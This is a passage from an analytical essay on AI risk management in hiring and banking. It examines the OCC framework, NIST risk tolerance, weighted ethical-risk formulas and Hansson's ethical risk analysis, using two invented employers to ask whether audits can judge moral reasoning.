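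The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Under this method, controls should get stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a crude rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. If the hiring employer were a bank, the same language model would need stricter controls once it started emailing rejections by itself.

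Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors that may go into the classification, including whether a decision can be reversed, its effect on customers, how autonomously the system acts and whether anyone can explain its output. A bank can then match the form of human oversight to the risk. A human "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A recruiter with 20 seconds to review each rejection would formally be in the loop but would have little practical ability to intervene.

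Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Banks need not define a separate tolerance for AI risk, because the OCC wants them to treat AI as something that changes their existing operational, compliance and credit risks. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also means that banks consider harm to an unfairly rejected borrower mostly as a risk to themselves, for example as a breach of lending law.

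In a related change, federal regulators introduced standards in August meant to direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators in October to scrap these limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. The regulators are right that a bank can have good paperwork and still be unsound, but missing records are often the first sign of an ethical risk, long before the bank loses money.

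### Who sets the tolerance, and who bears the risk

All these documents rely on a risk limit that somebody else has to set. NIST says its framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance because acceptable risk depends heavily on the setting and changes over time. A 5% error rate might be fine for sorting holiday photos but unacceptable for diagnosing cancer. NIST refers organisations to existing laws, professional standards and industry norms, and expects them to set a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none. It concedes that a risk-management framework may not yet be much use where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance.

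NIST's definition of risk tolerance as "readiness to bear the risk" poses a more serious difficulty. It suits a company that might lose its own money, but the employer's management accepted a risk that falls on job applicants when it decided that 20 people a year could lose an interview through any single fault.

Some arithmetic shows how this can distort a decision. Spending ten extra minutes on each of the 120 near misses takes 20 hours a year, which costs $1,000 at $50 an hour. It prevents 15 wrongful rejections, each of which would have lost an applicant an interview. Suppose one wrongful rejection in a thousand leads to a claim that costs the employer $50,000, an average of $50 per rejection. The reading then saves the employer $750, less than it costs. Suppose also that one interview in five leads to a job worth $5,000 more to the applicant than her next-best option. Each lost interview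 then costs an applicant $1,000 on average, so the reading saves applicants $15,000. An employer that defines risk as only its own losses would still consider the reading a waste.

A company can correct for this by counting applicants' losses as its own, as the ISO/IEC impact assessment encourages, or by giving some applicants a say in setting the limit. Courts and regulators can correct for it by making wrongful rejections more expensive for the employer. If their average cost rose from $50 to $70, the reading would pay for itself.

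*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators, rather than companies, set the acceptable level for each kind of risk, and that developers of the most capable AI systems prove they are below it. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where designers of American reactors must show that they expect serious damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 10,000 for widespread, significant increases in discrimination in areas such as hiring.

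Shifting the burden of proof is the more persuasive part of the proposal. Wasil and colleagues stress that their numbers are only examples, but real ones would be hard to write. The examples give no period or unit, so a reader cannot tell whether 1 in 10,000 applies per year, per model or to all models together. Nuclear engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for discrimination. The approach looks more practical for a narrow tool. A regulator could require vendors of hiring tools to show by paired tests that a career break lowers the chance of an interview by no more than, say, one percentage point.

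### Trade-offs

Treating one risk can worsen another, as the letters to rejected applicants did. According to NIST, making a system easier to interpret may reduce privacy, a more accurate system may be harder to interpret, and when data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy may lower accuracy and so affect fairness. NIST says analyses can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but they "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". That choice depends on the values at play, and the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it.

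Suppose the employer compares its tool with the simple points system. The points system would give all 10,500 rejected applicants a true reason, whereas the tool gives 1,050 of them a false one. But because the points system cannot judge free text, it would wrongly put 70 more people a year below the cut-off. Choosing it would mean one extra lost interview for every 15 people who get a true reason instead of a false one. Better testing could make that rate more precise, but the employer would still have to judge whether the exchange is worth making.

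Despite NIST's statement, the analysis is still worth doing because it can rule out bad options. If a third tool gave more false reasons than the current one and also lost more interviews, the employer could reject it without deciding how much either problem matters. Some apparent trade-offs also turn out not to be real. Removing the deduction for career breaks might have made the scores less accurate, but if the deduction never predicted job performance, the employer gives up nothing by dropping it. The employer then needs value judgements to choose among the remaining options, each of which is better than the others in some respect.

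### Ethical risk as an optimisation problem

*Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* turns such choices into mathematics, which makes the value judgements unusually easy to find. A panel of experts gives each risk a likelihood and a severity, and a formula combines them into a score *q*. For each ethical requirement, such as transparency or fairness, the experts set a limit *c*. They also choose weights *m* between 0 and 1 to express how closely each risk bears on each requirement. A system is acceptable if, for every requirement *i*, the weighted average of the risk scores stays within the limit:

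Σⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ*q*ⱼ / Σⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ ≤ *c*ᵢ

The formula for *q* already contains a judgement. Suppose the experts rate the missing reasons at 0.8 for likelihood and 0.5 for severity, and the career-break problem at 0.3 and 0.9. The paper offers three formulas:

| Formula | Missing reasons | Career breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of likelihood and severity | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood × severity | 0.40 | 0.27 |
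| Likelihood × severity² | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The missing reasons are the bigger risk under two of the formulas but the smaller risk under the third, which gives more weight to severity. Choosing a formula therefore means deciding how far many small wrongs can outweigh a few serious ones.

The weights matter just as much, because they can change whether a tool passes even when nothing about the tool changes. This example uses the scores from the second formula, a fairness limit of 0.3 and full fairness weight for the career-break problem. If the experts think that missing reasons have little to do with fairness and give them a weight of 0.1, the average is (0.04 + 0.27)/1.1 = 0.28, and the tool passes. If they think people can hardly contest unfair treatment without reasons and choose 0.5, the average is (0.20 + 0.27)/1.5 = 0.31, and the tool fails.

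Because mitigation costs money, the paper then uses a computer to find the least demanding targets, which are the scores that make the lowest risk as high as possible while keeping every requirement within its limit. In this form the problem hardly needs a computer. A weighted average can never be smaller than the smallest number in it, so the lowest risk cannot exceed the strictest limit, and setting every risk equal to that limit satisfies all the requirements. The best result is therefore determined by the strictest limit, which is a value judgement. If the transparency limit is 0.5, the target in the example is 0.3 for both risks, whatever the weights. On the whole-number scales that the paper uses for its tests, the target is the highest available score within the strictest limit.

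The weights matter again when some risks can't be reduced enough, and the paper suggests adding minimum scores for this case. If the vendor cannot get the missing reasons below 0.40, the score for the career-break problem must be low enough to compensate. With a weight of 0.1, it can be as high as 0.29, so the present 0.27 is good enough. With a weight of 0.5, it must fall to 0.25. The weight therefore determines how much unfairness must be reduced to offset opacity, and the computer applies whatever weight the experts entered.

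The paper says its method lets experts select measures "with objectivity". The calculation is objective in that anyone with the same inputs gets the same answer. Its main advantage over a consensus reached in a meeting is that critics can see the limits, weights and formula and try others. The tests measured how fast three programs solved 810 randomly generated problems. They involved no real medical system, so they provide no evidence that the method would benefit patients.

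### Whether following a framework reduces harm

Most of the available evidence concerns what organisations do, and the older figures are poor. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of large companies in 2022, in which 76% had made commitments on AI ethics, employed people to work on it or published ideas about it, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% kept a log of incidents. A public commitment is therefore weak evidence of what a company routinely does. The paper also cites a McKinsey survey in which 17% of companies said in 2022 that they were working to reduce bias, up from 13% in 2019. These figures predate NIST's framework, so they cannot show whether it helped, and practice has probably changed considerably since.

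Maturity models try to measure that routine. Dotan and colleagues built one from NIST's framework, with 60 statements under nine topics for an evaluator to score, such as that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias in its AI systems. They left out claims such as "our AI systems are fair" because an evaluator can check actions more easily than abstractions. As a result, an employer that carefully documented 90 lost interviews a year could score higher than one with a fair tool and no records. Evaluators may also score only the nine topics, or skip statements that don't suit a system's stage of development. This flexibility accommodates small companies but makes scores hard to compare between companies. Dotan and colleagues tried the model out on a convenience sample of founders, investors and ethics experts, and left case studies for later work.

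Controlled studies come closer to showing whether risk management reduces harm, but they have measured only intermediate steps. In the user study of Farsight, a tool that prompts developers to think about harms, 42 people who build AI prototypes became better at identifying potential harms by themselves. Whether they went on to build less harmful products is unknown. No published study appears to compare the harm done by organisations that follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 with the harm done by similar organisations that don't.

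Older voluntary schemes have a mixed record. In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel found that those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard on which ISO/IEC 42001 is modelled, were more likely to survive and grew faster than those that didn't. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme, were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no real penalties for members that ignored it. Companies choose whether to join such schemes, so neither study can fully separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't.

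AI allows a better test of impact assessments, because edited CVs cost little to produce and a vendor can run them through many clients' systems. A vendor with 100 clients could randomly choose 50 to carry out an impact assessment this year, while the other 50 wait until next year. It could then send the same pairs of CVs, with and without a career break, through all 100 systems and count the interviews lost because of the break in each group.

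## Can a risk process judge moral reasoning?

Even after the vendor's fix and the extra reading by recruiters, nine applicants a year still lose an interview because of a career break. A senior manager has accepted this in writing. An auditor can check the count, the signature and the limit of 20, but it is much less clear whether the same records would show if the manager had good reasons.

### What an assessment would examine

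Moral reasoning means identifying the morally relevant considerations in a case and weighing them to reach a decision. Anyone who wants to assess it has three things to find out:

1. Did the decision-makers see what was relevant? A manager who never asked why people had career breaks could miss that many of them had been looking after children.
2. Did they weigh it on a principle they could defend? "Accept an error if every alternative would treat applicants worse" is a principle the manager could explain to the nine people in person. "Accept an error if nobody will notice" is not.
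3. Did the reasons they gave actually drive the decision? Managers sometimes decide on cost and then ask a colleague to write a paragraph about fairness.

Good results don't prove that the reasoning behind them was sound. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by chance, does very well. Lazar uses the case to make a point about self-determination, but it also shows that a string of right decisions can come from reasoning that no one should copy. Careful people can also make wrong decisions because they lack a fact they had no way of knowing.

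### Justification, explanation and compliance

Writers on AI disagree about how explanation and justification are related. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) follows legal usage and defines an explanation as the main factors that led to a decision. It defines a justification as an account of why the decision is right and just, and treats the explanation as part of that account. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey with a looser definition, in which a justification says why a decision is good and may or may not say how it was reached. Under that definition, people can justify a decision with reasons that played no part in making it.

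Lazar uses two terms to avoid the confusion. A "mere justification" is an account of why an act was permissible or impermissible, while a "justifying explanation" also covers how and why the act came about. Compliance differs from both, since it means only that the organisation did what a rule requires.

| What the employer might say about the nine lost interviews | What it is | How to check it |
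|---|---|---|
| "Nine is below our limit, and a senior manager signed" | Compliance | Read the policy and the register |
| "We stopped at nine because rejected applicants rarely sue" | Explanation | Find out what the managers discussed |
| "Every alternative would treat applicants worse" | Mere justification | Compare the alternatives |
| "We stopped at nine because every alternative would treat applicants worse" | Justifying explanation | Compare the alternatives and find out what the managers discussed |

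An employer could truthfully say everything in the table except the last line.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue as follows that a risk process is unable to judge moral reasoning:

1. People who judge a decision by a risk process look at its expected consequences and at whether the organisation completed the required steps.
2. The moral quality of a decision also depends on whose claims the decision-makers respected, who bears the risk for whose benefit, and which reasons they acted on.
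3. Two decisions can have the same expected consequences and the same completed steps, yet differ in these other respects.
4. So nobody can tell such decisions apart by a risk process alone.

The logic is sound because a verdict that depends only on certain inputs must be the same whenever those inputs are the same. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the premises.

The argument can be tested with two invented employers, Alder and Birch. Both buy the same screening tool, receive the same 12,000 applications and apply the same fixes, and each still wrongfully rejects nine applicants a year because of career breaks. Their risk registers are identical, including the scores, the risk owner's job title and the signed acceptance.

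Alder's managers accepted the nine after looking for something better. Recruiters working without the tool would wrongly reject 30 people a year for a career break. A simple points system would wrongly put 70 more applicants below the cut-off. Extending the extra reading to applicants with lower scores would take time from the near misses, where it does more good.

Birch's managers asked a lawyer, who estimated that claims would cost an average of $50 per wrongful rejection, or $450 a year for all nine. They had paid for the extra reading only because the lawyer thought more than 20 cases a year might attract a class action, and nobody at the meeting mentioned what applicants lose.

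Most people would say that Alder reasoned well and Birch did not, although the two treat their applicants identically. An auditor who compared their registers would find no difference. In 1785, Immanuel Kant described a similar case, in which a shopkeeper charges every customer a fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant held that the shopkeeper acts as duty requires but that his action has no moral worth.

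### Do risk processes cover only consequences and steps?

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, gives the sceptic considerable support in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She argues that lawmakers who treat harms as risks have already made a value-laden choice. Risk analysts look at whole populations, so they can dismiss even an immense harm to one person if the collective benefit is large enough. They also prioritise what they can count, which Kaminski says leaves out questions of morality and fairness. Regulators who think in terms of risk usually try to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom ask whether anyone should use it at all.

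A number can also hide a moral decision. Kaminski's example is the regulation of cancer-causing substances in food. Regulators who had only animal studies used a factor of 100 to apply the results to humans. The factor looked scientific, but it reflected their own judgement about how cautious to be. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this practice a "science charade". The employer's limit of 20 wrongly scored applicants hides a similar judgement. The register compares nine with 20 and records a pass, but omits the argument for why 20 was tolerable.

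Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, asks who decides which risks matter, and to whom, and argues that regulators make their decisions look more legitimate by presenting risk analysis as objective. A regulator with limited money may have to weigh the loss of biodiversity against poverty, and no formula can determine which is worse because the two have no common unit. Fry is right that risk analysis depends on value judgments made before any calculation. But so does every form of governance, as Fry accepts, which is a reason to state those judgments openly rather than give up on risk analysis.

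ForHumanity (2022), a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, made a similar complaint in its comment on the second draft of NIST's framework, saying that the risks of "Ethical Choice" remained neglected. It argued that people often share a moral outlook but disagree under the pressure of a specific decision. Such decisions then fall to designers and data scientists who have no training in ethics and may not realise that they are making them. ForHumanity wanted NIST to name ethical risk as a critical consideration and to have objective, expert evaluators manage it.

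In the same letter, ForHumanity complained that the draft did not mention residual risk, which the organization defined as the sum of all unmitigated risks. The final framework, released four months later, includes that definition word for word but has no category for ethical choice.

ForHumanity has an interest here, since it trains and accredits people in its own risk-management method. The diagnosis is still plausible, because engineers can make a moral choice just by picking a fairness technique. The remedy is less convincing. A trained evaluator would probably notice considerations that an engineer misses, but no qualification establishes which principle for weighing them is correct. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study were experts, yet they judged by different priorities.

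Defenders of the frameworks can reply to the sceptic that some rules don't weigh consequences case by case. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses however large their benefits, including social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, tools that infer people's emotions at work. Other rules for stopping a project depend on a risk score. In New South Wales, as Fry describes, government teams rate the residual risk of an AI project against five ethics principles, and the result determines whether they continue, change, review or stop it. A team that underrates the risk will also miss the signal to stop. Neither kind of rule would distinguish Alder from Birch, because both apply to what an organisation does, whatever its reasons.

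Consultation comes closer. If Birch had been required to ask rejected applicants how much an interview mattered to them, its managers would at least have heard the answer. But the duty to consult is often weak. Kaminski notes that under the EU's data protection law, companies conducting an impact assessment must seek the views of affected people only "where appropriate". Official guidelines suggest that a survey may be enough, and a company that consults nobody must document why. Kaminski also warns that frequent consultation can overburden the communities most exposed to AI.

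ISO/IEC also asks organisations to justify their fairness criteria in writing, and NIST expects them to be able to justify how they handle trade-offs. The sceptic's opening claim is therefore wrong about what the documents contain. A narrower version of it still holds, because the frameworks give outsiders hardly any standard for judging whether an organisation's reasons are good.

Another reply is that an organisation can record rights violations as harms in its risk register. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) builds such a method on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Evaluators choose tasks that matter for people's rights in a particular use, design metrics for the risks, and interpret the results in terms of rights. The paper tries the method on political news journalism. In hiring, an employer could give unequal treatment its own entry in the register, even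 if no applicant lost money.

Scoring rights is an improvement on counting lost interviews, but a large enough benefit can outweigh any score, and people usually invoke rights to rule out such trades. The employer could effectively ban violations in certain rows by adding a rule that no benefit offsets them, but Alder and Birch would still have the same rows and scores.

### Hansson on weighing expected harm

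In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues against judging risks by multiplying probability by severity and adding up the products across everyone affected. His example is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job, or she can release the gas, which exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if she sends the repairman and 10 if she releases the gas, so by this method she should send him. Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

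A version with closer numbers is harder to dismiss, since many readers will think that saving about nine lives is worth some unfairness. *Risk* (2007), Hansson's since-revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of being killed with exposing each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so minimising them still means choosing the very likely death of one person, for a gain of a tenth of an expected life.

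Hansson also objects that the sum ignores who gains and who loses. He describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh its total health risks. Its neighbours bear all the health risks and get only a small share of the benefits, but the factory still counts as a net gain in a standard analysis. In a separate article, he calls this approach collectivist and says it is the norm in conventional risk analysis.

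The hiring case has the same structure. The tool costs nine people with career breaks an interview and misreads 12 two-column CVs, so at most 21 people a year lose out. Recruiters working alone would wrongly reject 30 people with career breaks, but they can read two columns perfectly well. On the total, the tool wins by 21 to 30. Now look at the groups:

| Applicants | Risk with recruiters alone | Risk with the tool |
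|---|---|---|
| 600 with a career break | 5% | 1.5% |
| 600 with a two-column CV | 0% | Up to 2% |

The tool makes one group safer by exposing the other to a new risk. That may be acceptable, but the total doesn't show that anybody needs to justify it.

Hansson starts instead from everyone's right not to be exposed to risk by others. Other considerations can override this right, and he tries to specify when. He can't require every risk to benefit the person exposed to it, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car trip, so the requirement would forbid nearly all driving. But people exchange risks. A driver endangers her neighbours and they endanger her, and all of them may be better off than if nobody drove. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different kinds of risk. He also requires the exchanges to be fair, because otherwise a society could give almost all its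 dangerous work to one class, as long as that class's members did slightly better than they would outside society. His rule allows people to expose someone to a risk only within a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits her too.

An employer that followed this rule would have to justify the tool to the two-column applicant by how it affects her, not just by showing that fewer people lose out overall. It might say that the tool also protects her from mistakes that tired recruiters make.

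The rule is harder to apply than a multiplication. Hansson calls it preliminary, and people will disagree about what is equitable. Rights are also hard to apply to small probabilities. Steigleder says in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right against imposed risks would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but that a rights-based ethics can't treat such risks as insignificant. Robert Nozick objected to ignoring every risk below some threshold, and Hansson repeats his argument that a tradition in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights has no principled place to draw such a line.

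### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists hold that only outcomes matter in the end, so they deny that Alder's decision was better than Birch's. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that someone who saves a drowning person does what is morally right, whether from duty or in the hope of payment, though the motive affects what we think of the rescuer. On this view, Birch's managers did the right thing but are not very admirable.

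Consequentialists can also accept much of Hansson's criticism without giving up their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that utilitarianism does not by itself require anyone to maximise expected utility. Someone who judges by outcomes could give extra weight to people who face a high risk, or count an unfair distribution as a bad outcome. Hansson's cases are therefore a stronger objection to multiplying likelihood by severity and adding up the results, as most risk registers do, than to consequentialism in general.

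The encyclopedia disputes that a broad enough list of outcomes would capture everything. It contrasts throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing one down without checking whether anybody is below. An analyst could count intentions and violated rights as outcomes, but the wrong of taking the risk is not a property of any particular outcome. If the careless thrower's brick hits nobody, the thrower has still done something wrong, even though nothing bad resulted.

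A risk register can record a moral judgement, but people have to make that judgement without it. For example, an analyst could list "exposed someone to an unjustified risk" as a separate event, but someone must first decide that the risk was unjustified.

Much of this dispute does not affect register design. Whichever theory is right, a company can record who bears each risk and who benefits, as the table of career breaks and two-column CVs does. An outsider can check these facts about the decision, but the reasons the managers acted on are harder to check.

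### Whether motives should count

Regulators have good reasons not to judge motives. They can measure wrongful rejections but can't observe a manager's motives, and a rule against bad motives would mostly catch people who admit to them. A regulator that punished Birch and spared Alder, when both treated applicants identically, would also have trouble explaining what Birch should have done differently. Applicants might reasonably prefer inspectors to spend their time on employers with 90 wrongful rejections.

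The law examines motives when they are part of what makes an act illegal. Since 1991, an American employer has violated federal law if race or sex was a motivating factor in an employment decision. This is true even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway, although the remedies are then limited. Courts can order a company to hand over emails and can question managers under oath, but a certifier who visits for a few days can do neither.

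Lazar offers a way to examine an institution's reasons without analyzing anyone's private motives. The institution can say what procedures it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale the decision-makers had before them, who had authority and whether it treated like cases alike. Lazar is writing about those who govern others, including some technology companies, and it is debatable whether an ordinary employer governs its applicants. The distinction between reasons and private motives is still useful for Birch, whose managers based their decision on a lawyer's memo about claims, which an outsider could in principle read.

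He also responds to people who would judge only by results. Patients sensibly accept a treatment that works even if nobody knows why, because researchers can test it in trials and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests are aligned with their own. These conditions are mostly missing in hiring, where an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed and saves money by reading fewer CVs. Where results are hard to verify and interests conflict, the reasons behind a decision are some of the best evidence about whether people can rely on it.

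An organisation's reasons also predict what it will do next. Suppose the vendor offers Alder and Birch an upgrade for $2,000 a year that cuts wrongful rejections from nine to two. Birch would save $350 in legal costs, so it declines. Alder counts the cost to applicants, who lose an average of $1,000 for each lost interview. It values preventing seven wrongful rejections at $7,000, so it buys the upgrade. Birch would buy it only if each wrongful rejection cost Birch more than about $286.

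A year later the registers differ, nine to two. The sceptic was right that two decisions can match on paper, but different reasons tend to produce different conduct once conditions change. A consequentialist therefore has a practical reason to care about motives. This does little to help the seven people at Birch who lose an interview in the meantime, or a buyer who wants to know today which company to trust.

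### Whether fuller documentation would help

Adding a column for reasons would not necessarily distinguish Alder's reasoning from Birch's. Alder's managers would write that every alternative they examined treated applicants worse. Birch's compliance officer could write the same sentence after the meeting, and it would be true because the alternatives are worse. An auditor could check the figures of 30 and 70, find them correct and approve both entries.

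Birch can at least justify its decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns about a more worrying case, in which someone gives seemingly rational grounds for an otherwise unjustifiable decision so that the people affected won't question it. A required field for reasons gives an organisation an opportunity to do this.

A study of forensic software provides evidence that loosely worded requirements can let unsatisfactory work pass an audit. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined a standard for software that American crime laboratories use to analyse mixed DNA samples. Before a laboratory uses the software in criminal cases, it must test how well the software works and for which kinds of sample. Jin and colleagues read five reports of these tests. All five could pass as compliant with the standard, but all fell short of what its drafters said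 they wanted.

The standard defines validation partly as meeting "predetermined specifications", but it doesn't require laboratories to write any down. One laboratory found that its software missed true contributors to a sample in up to 16% of tests and wrongly included other people in up to 1.3%. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had not said what results it expected. Another laboratory recorded several misses and said that a trained analyst would notice the problem and run the software again, but it had not tested whether analysts do this.

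Jin and colleagues put much of the blame on requirements to "address" or "consider" something, which a laboratory can meet with little or no testing. AI standards use the same vocabulary. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to consider the results of its impact assessment when it assesses risks, and Birch could comply by considering them for five minutes. A reader may mistake compliance for quality, which can have serious consequences. In one criminal case, a federal court treated the software's compliance with such standards as a reason to admit its results as evidence.

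Five reports from one field can't show how often this happens with AI. Jin and colleagues also deliberately interpreted the standard permissively to see what it would allow, and a strict auditor might have failed some of the reports. But if a standard requires only that a justification exist, even a strict auditor can only ask to see one and has no basis for rejecting a bad one.

Better requirements would close part of the gap. A standard could require an employer to list the alternatives it rejected, how each would have harmed applicants, and who would have been harmed. An auditor could then notice a missing alternative or a group that nobody had thought about. The standard could also require the employer to state its principle in advance, so that an auditor could check whether the employer had applied that principle or invented one afterwards.

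It is harder to establish whether the stated reasons drove the decision. One entry will hardly ever show this, but many entries might. Suppose an auditor finds 40 decisions in Birch's register over three years, and in 12 of them the cheapest option for Birch was not the best one for applicants. If Birch chose the cheapest option all 12 times and wrote each time that applicants came first, the auditor would have good evidence that its stated reasons were not its real ones. Auditors who only sample records to check that each is complete would not look for that pattern.

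## Procedures that examine an organisation's reasons

Birch's compliance officer could copy Alder's justification for the nine lost interviews word for word, and an auditor who had only the register could not tell that it was copied. Several procedures are meant to make this harder. Some require an organisation to answer ethical questions before it decides, and others let outsiders ask the questions.

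### Ethical risk analysis

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes a three-step method that builds on Hansson's criticism of adding up expected harms. The analyst first sorts the people concerned into three roles: those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who make the decision. One person can have several roles, which gives seven possible combinations. Next, the analyst looks for combinations that are ethically troubling. The third step is a longer deliberation, in which the analyst weighs risk against benefit for each individual, examines the distribution of both, and considers people's rights and the power some have over others. The analyst also asks whether the exposed people knew about the risk and agreed to it, and whether someone could compensate them for their losses. Hansson wants the method to supplement ordinary risk analysis.

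A decision deserves particular suspicion when the people who make it and benefit from it bear little of the risk, because they have an incentive to take too much. So does one that puts the risk on people who neither benefit nor have a say, since they have no reason to accept it and no way to refuse.

For Alder and Birch, the roles look like this:

| People | Exposed to the risk? | Benefit? | Decide? |
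|---|---|---|---|
| 600 applicants with a career break | Yes | Yes, since recruiters alone would wrongly reject more of them | No |
| 600 applicants with a two-column CV | Yes | Not in any way that either employer has identified | No |
| The employer's managers | Hardly | Yes, since the tool saves recruiters' time | Yes |
| The vendor | Hardly | Yes, through its fees | Yes, about the scoring rules |

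In both registers, the 9 lost interviews and the 12 misread CVs are below the limit of 20, so neither entry requires action. The role table gives a reason to look again at the misread CVs, because applicants with two-column CVs bear a risk that recruiters would not impose on them, and they have no say in it and no identified benefit from it. Alder's managers overlooked this too, because they counted only people with career breaks when they compared the tool with recruiters. A cheap remedy would be to show applicants the text that the tool extracted from their CVs and let them correct it before they apply.

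The table is the same for both employers, so any difference between them can only appear in the deliberation. An analyst who asks how the managers weighed risk against benefit for an individual applicant would get a comparison of alternatives from Alder and a lawyer's memo about claims from Birch. The analyst would find this difference only by asking for the papers. The method is mainly used to judge how a decision distributes risk, which is the same for Alder and Birch.

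### Hansson's ideas in finance and medicine

The most detailed recent application concerns "rollups", services that make cryptocurrency transactions cheaper by processing them away from the main Ethereum blockchain. Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, classified the roles of users, operators and others, then compared this classification with data on 129 projects and a list of 32 incidents. Users get lower fees but bear most of the risk, while operators make the decisions and collect the fees.

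In 111 of the projects (86%), operators could instantly change the software that controls users' money. Ishmaev and colleagues gave these changes high priority because a bad one could cost users their money before they had time to withdraw. Few of the recorded incidents involved such changes. Most (19 of the 32) were outages and similar disruptions in the service that puts transactions in order, so a risk manager who ranked problems by past incidents would put outages first.

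The 86% figure came from a website that already tracked this weakness. The ethical analysis added a useful argument for taking the weakness seriously, but nobody has tested whether projects that follow the advice harm fewer users.

Medicine provides a less encouraging trial. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019), in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, tried Hansson's criteria for acceptable risk-taking on three health practices. All three can lead to overdiagnosis, in which a diagnosis does a patient more harm than good, often because the condition would never have become serious. They turned the criteria into four questions:

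| Question | Ideal breast screening | Commercial genome tests | Lower threshold for high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the practice seek justice? | Yes, in principle | No | No, on balance |
| Does it work to each individual's advantage? | Unclear | Unclear | No, on balance |
| Do people accept the risk? | No | Unclear | No |
| Do they have as much influence over it as is feasible for everyone? | No | No | No |

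All three practices failed the criterion on influence, so none met all the criteria. Rogers and colleagues doubt that any practice could meet that criterion, since even drivers have few formal ways to influence traffic rules. If none can, the criterion can't separate good practices from bad ones. They also found that the answers depend on how broadly one defines the practice. Nearly everyone gains from having a health service, but it is much less clear that everyone gains from a particular screening programme. An employer could exploit this by arguing that applicants benefit from "recruitment" in general. Rogers and colleagues still found the exercise valuable because it raised relevant questions, such as whether women who accept screening know that overdiagnosis is possible.

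### IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021, starts earlier, when engineers are still designing a system. In the hiring case it would suit the vendor better than the employer. The vendor first describes how employers will use the tool and whom it will affect. It then asks stakeholders which values are at stake, using questions from several ethical theories:

| Theory | Question | A possible answer about the hiring tool |
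|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Who gains and who loses? | Recruiters save time, but some good applicants lose an interview |
| Virtue ethics | How might regular use affect people's character? | Recruiters may stop reading CVs with an open mind |
| Duty ethics | Which duties do people consider binding? | Nobody should lose a job for having looked after a child |

The vendor may add questions from ethical traditions that matter where it sells the tool. It then ranks the values with its senior managers' agreement, and its engineers turn them into requirements. For example, the duty towards parents could become a requirement that a career break must not lower a score. The engineers could then test that removing the gap from a CV changes its score by at most one point.

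Risk analysis comes next. As Jedličková (2024) explains in *Ethical considerations in Risk management of autonomous and intelligent systems*, the team estimates how likely the design is to undermine each value and how serious that would be, chooses measures to address the risks, and regularly checks that they work. The calculations are similar to those in an ordinary risk register, but each entry is linked to the value concerned.

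That link helps answer the hardest question about moral reasoning, which is whether the stated reasons made any difference. If the vendor recorded the duty towards parents in March, wrote the requirement in April and removed the deduction for career breaks in May, the stated reason probably influenced the product. A paragraph about fairness probably had no effect if it didn't lead to a requirement.

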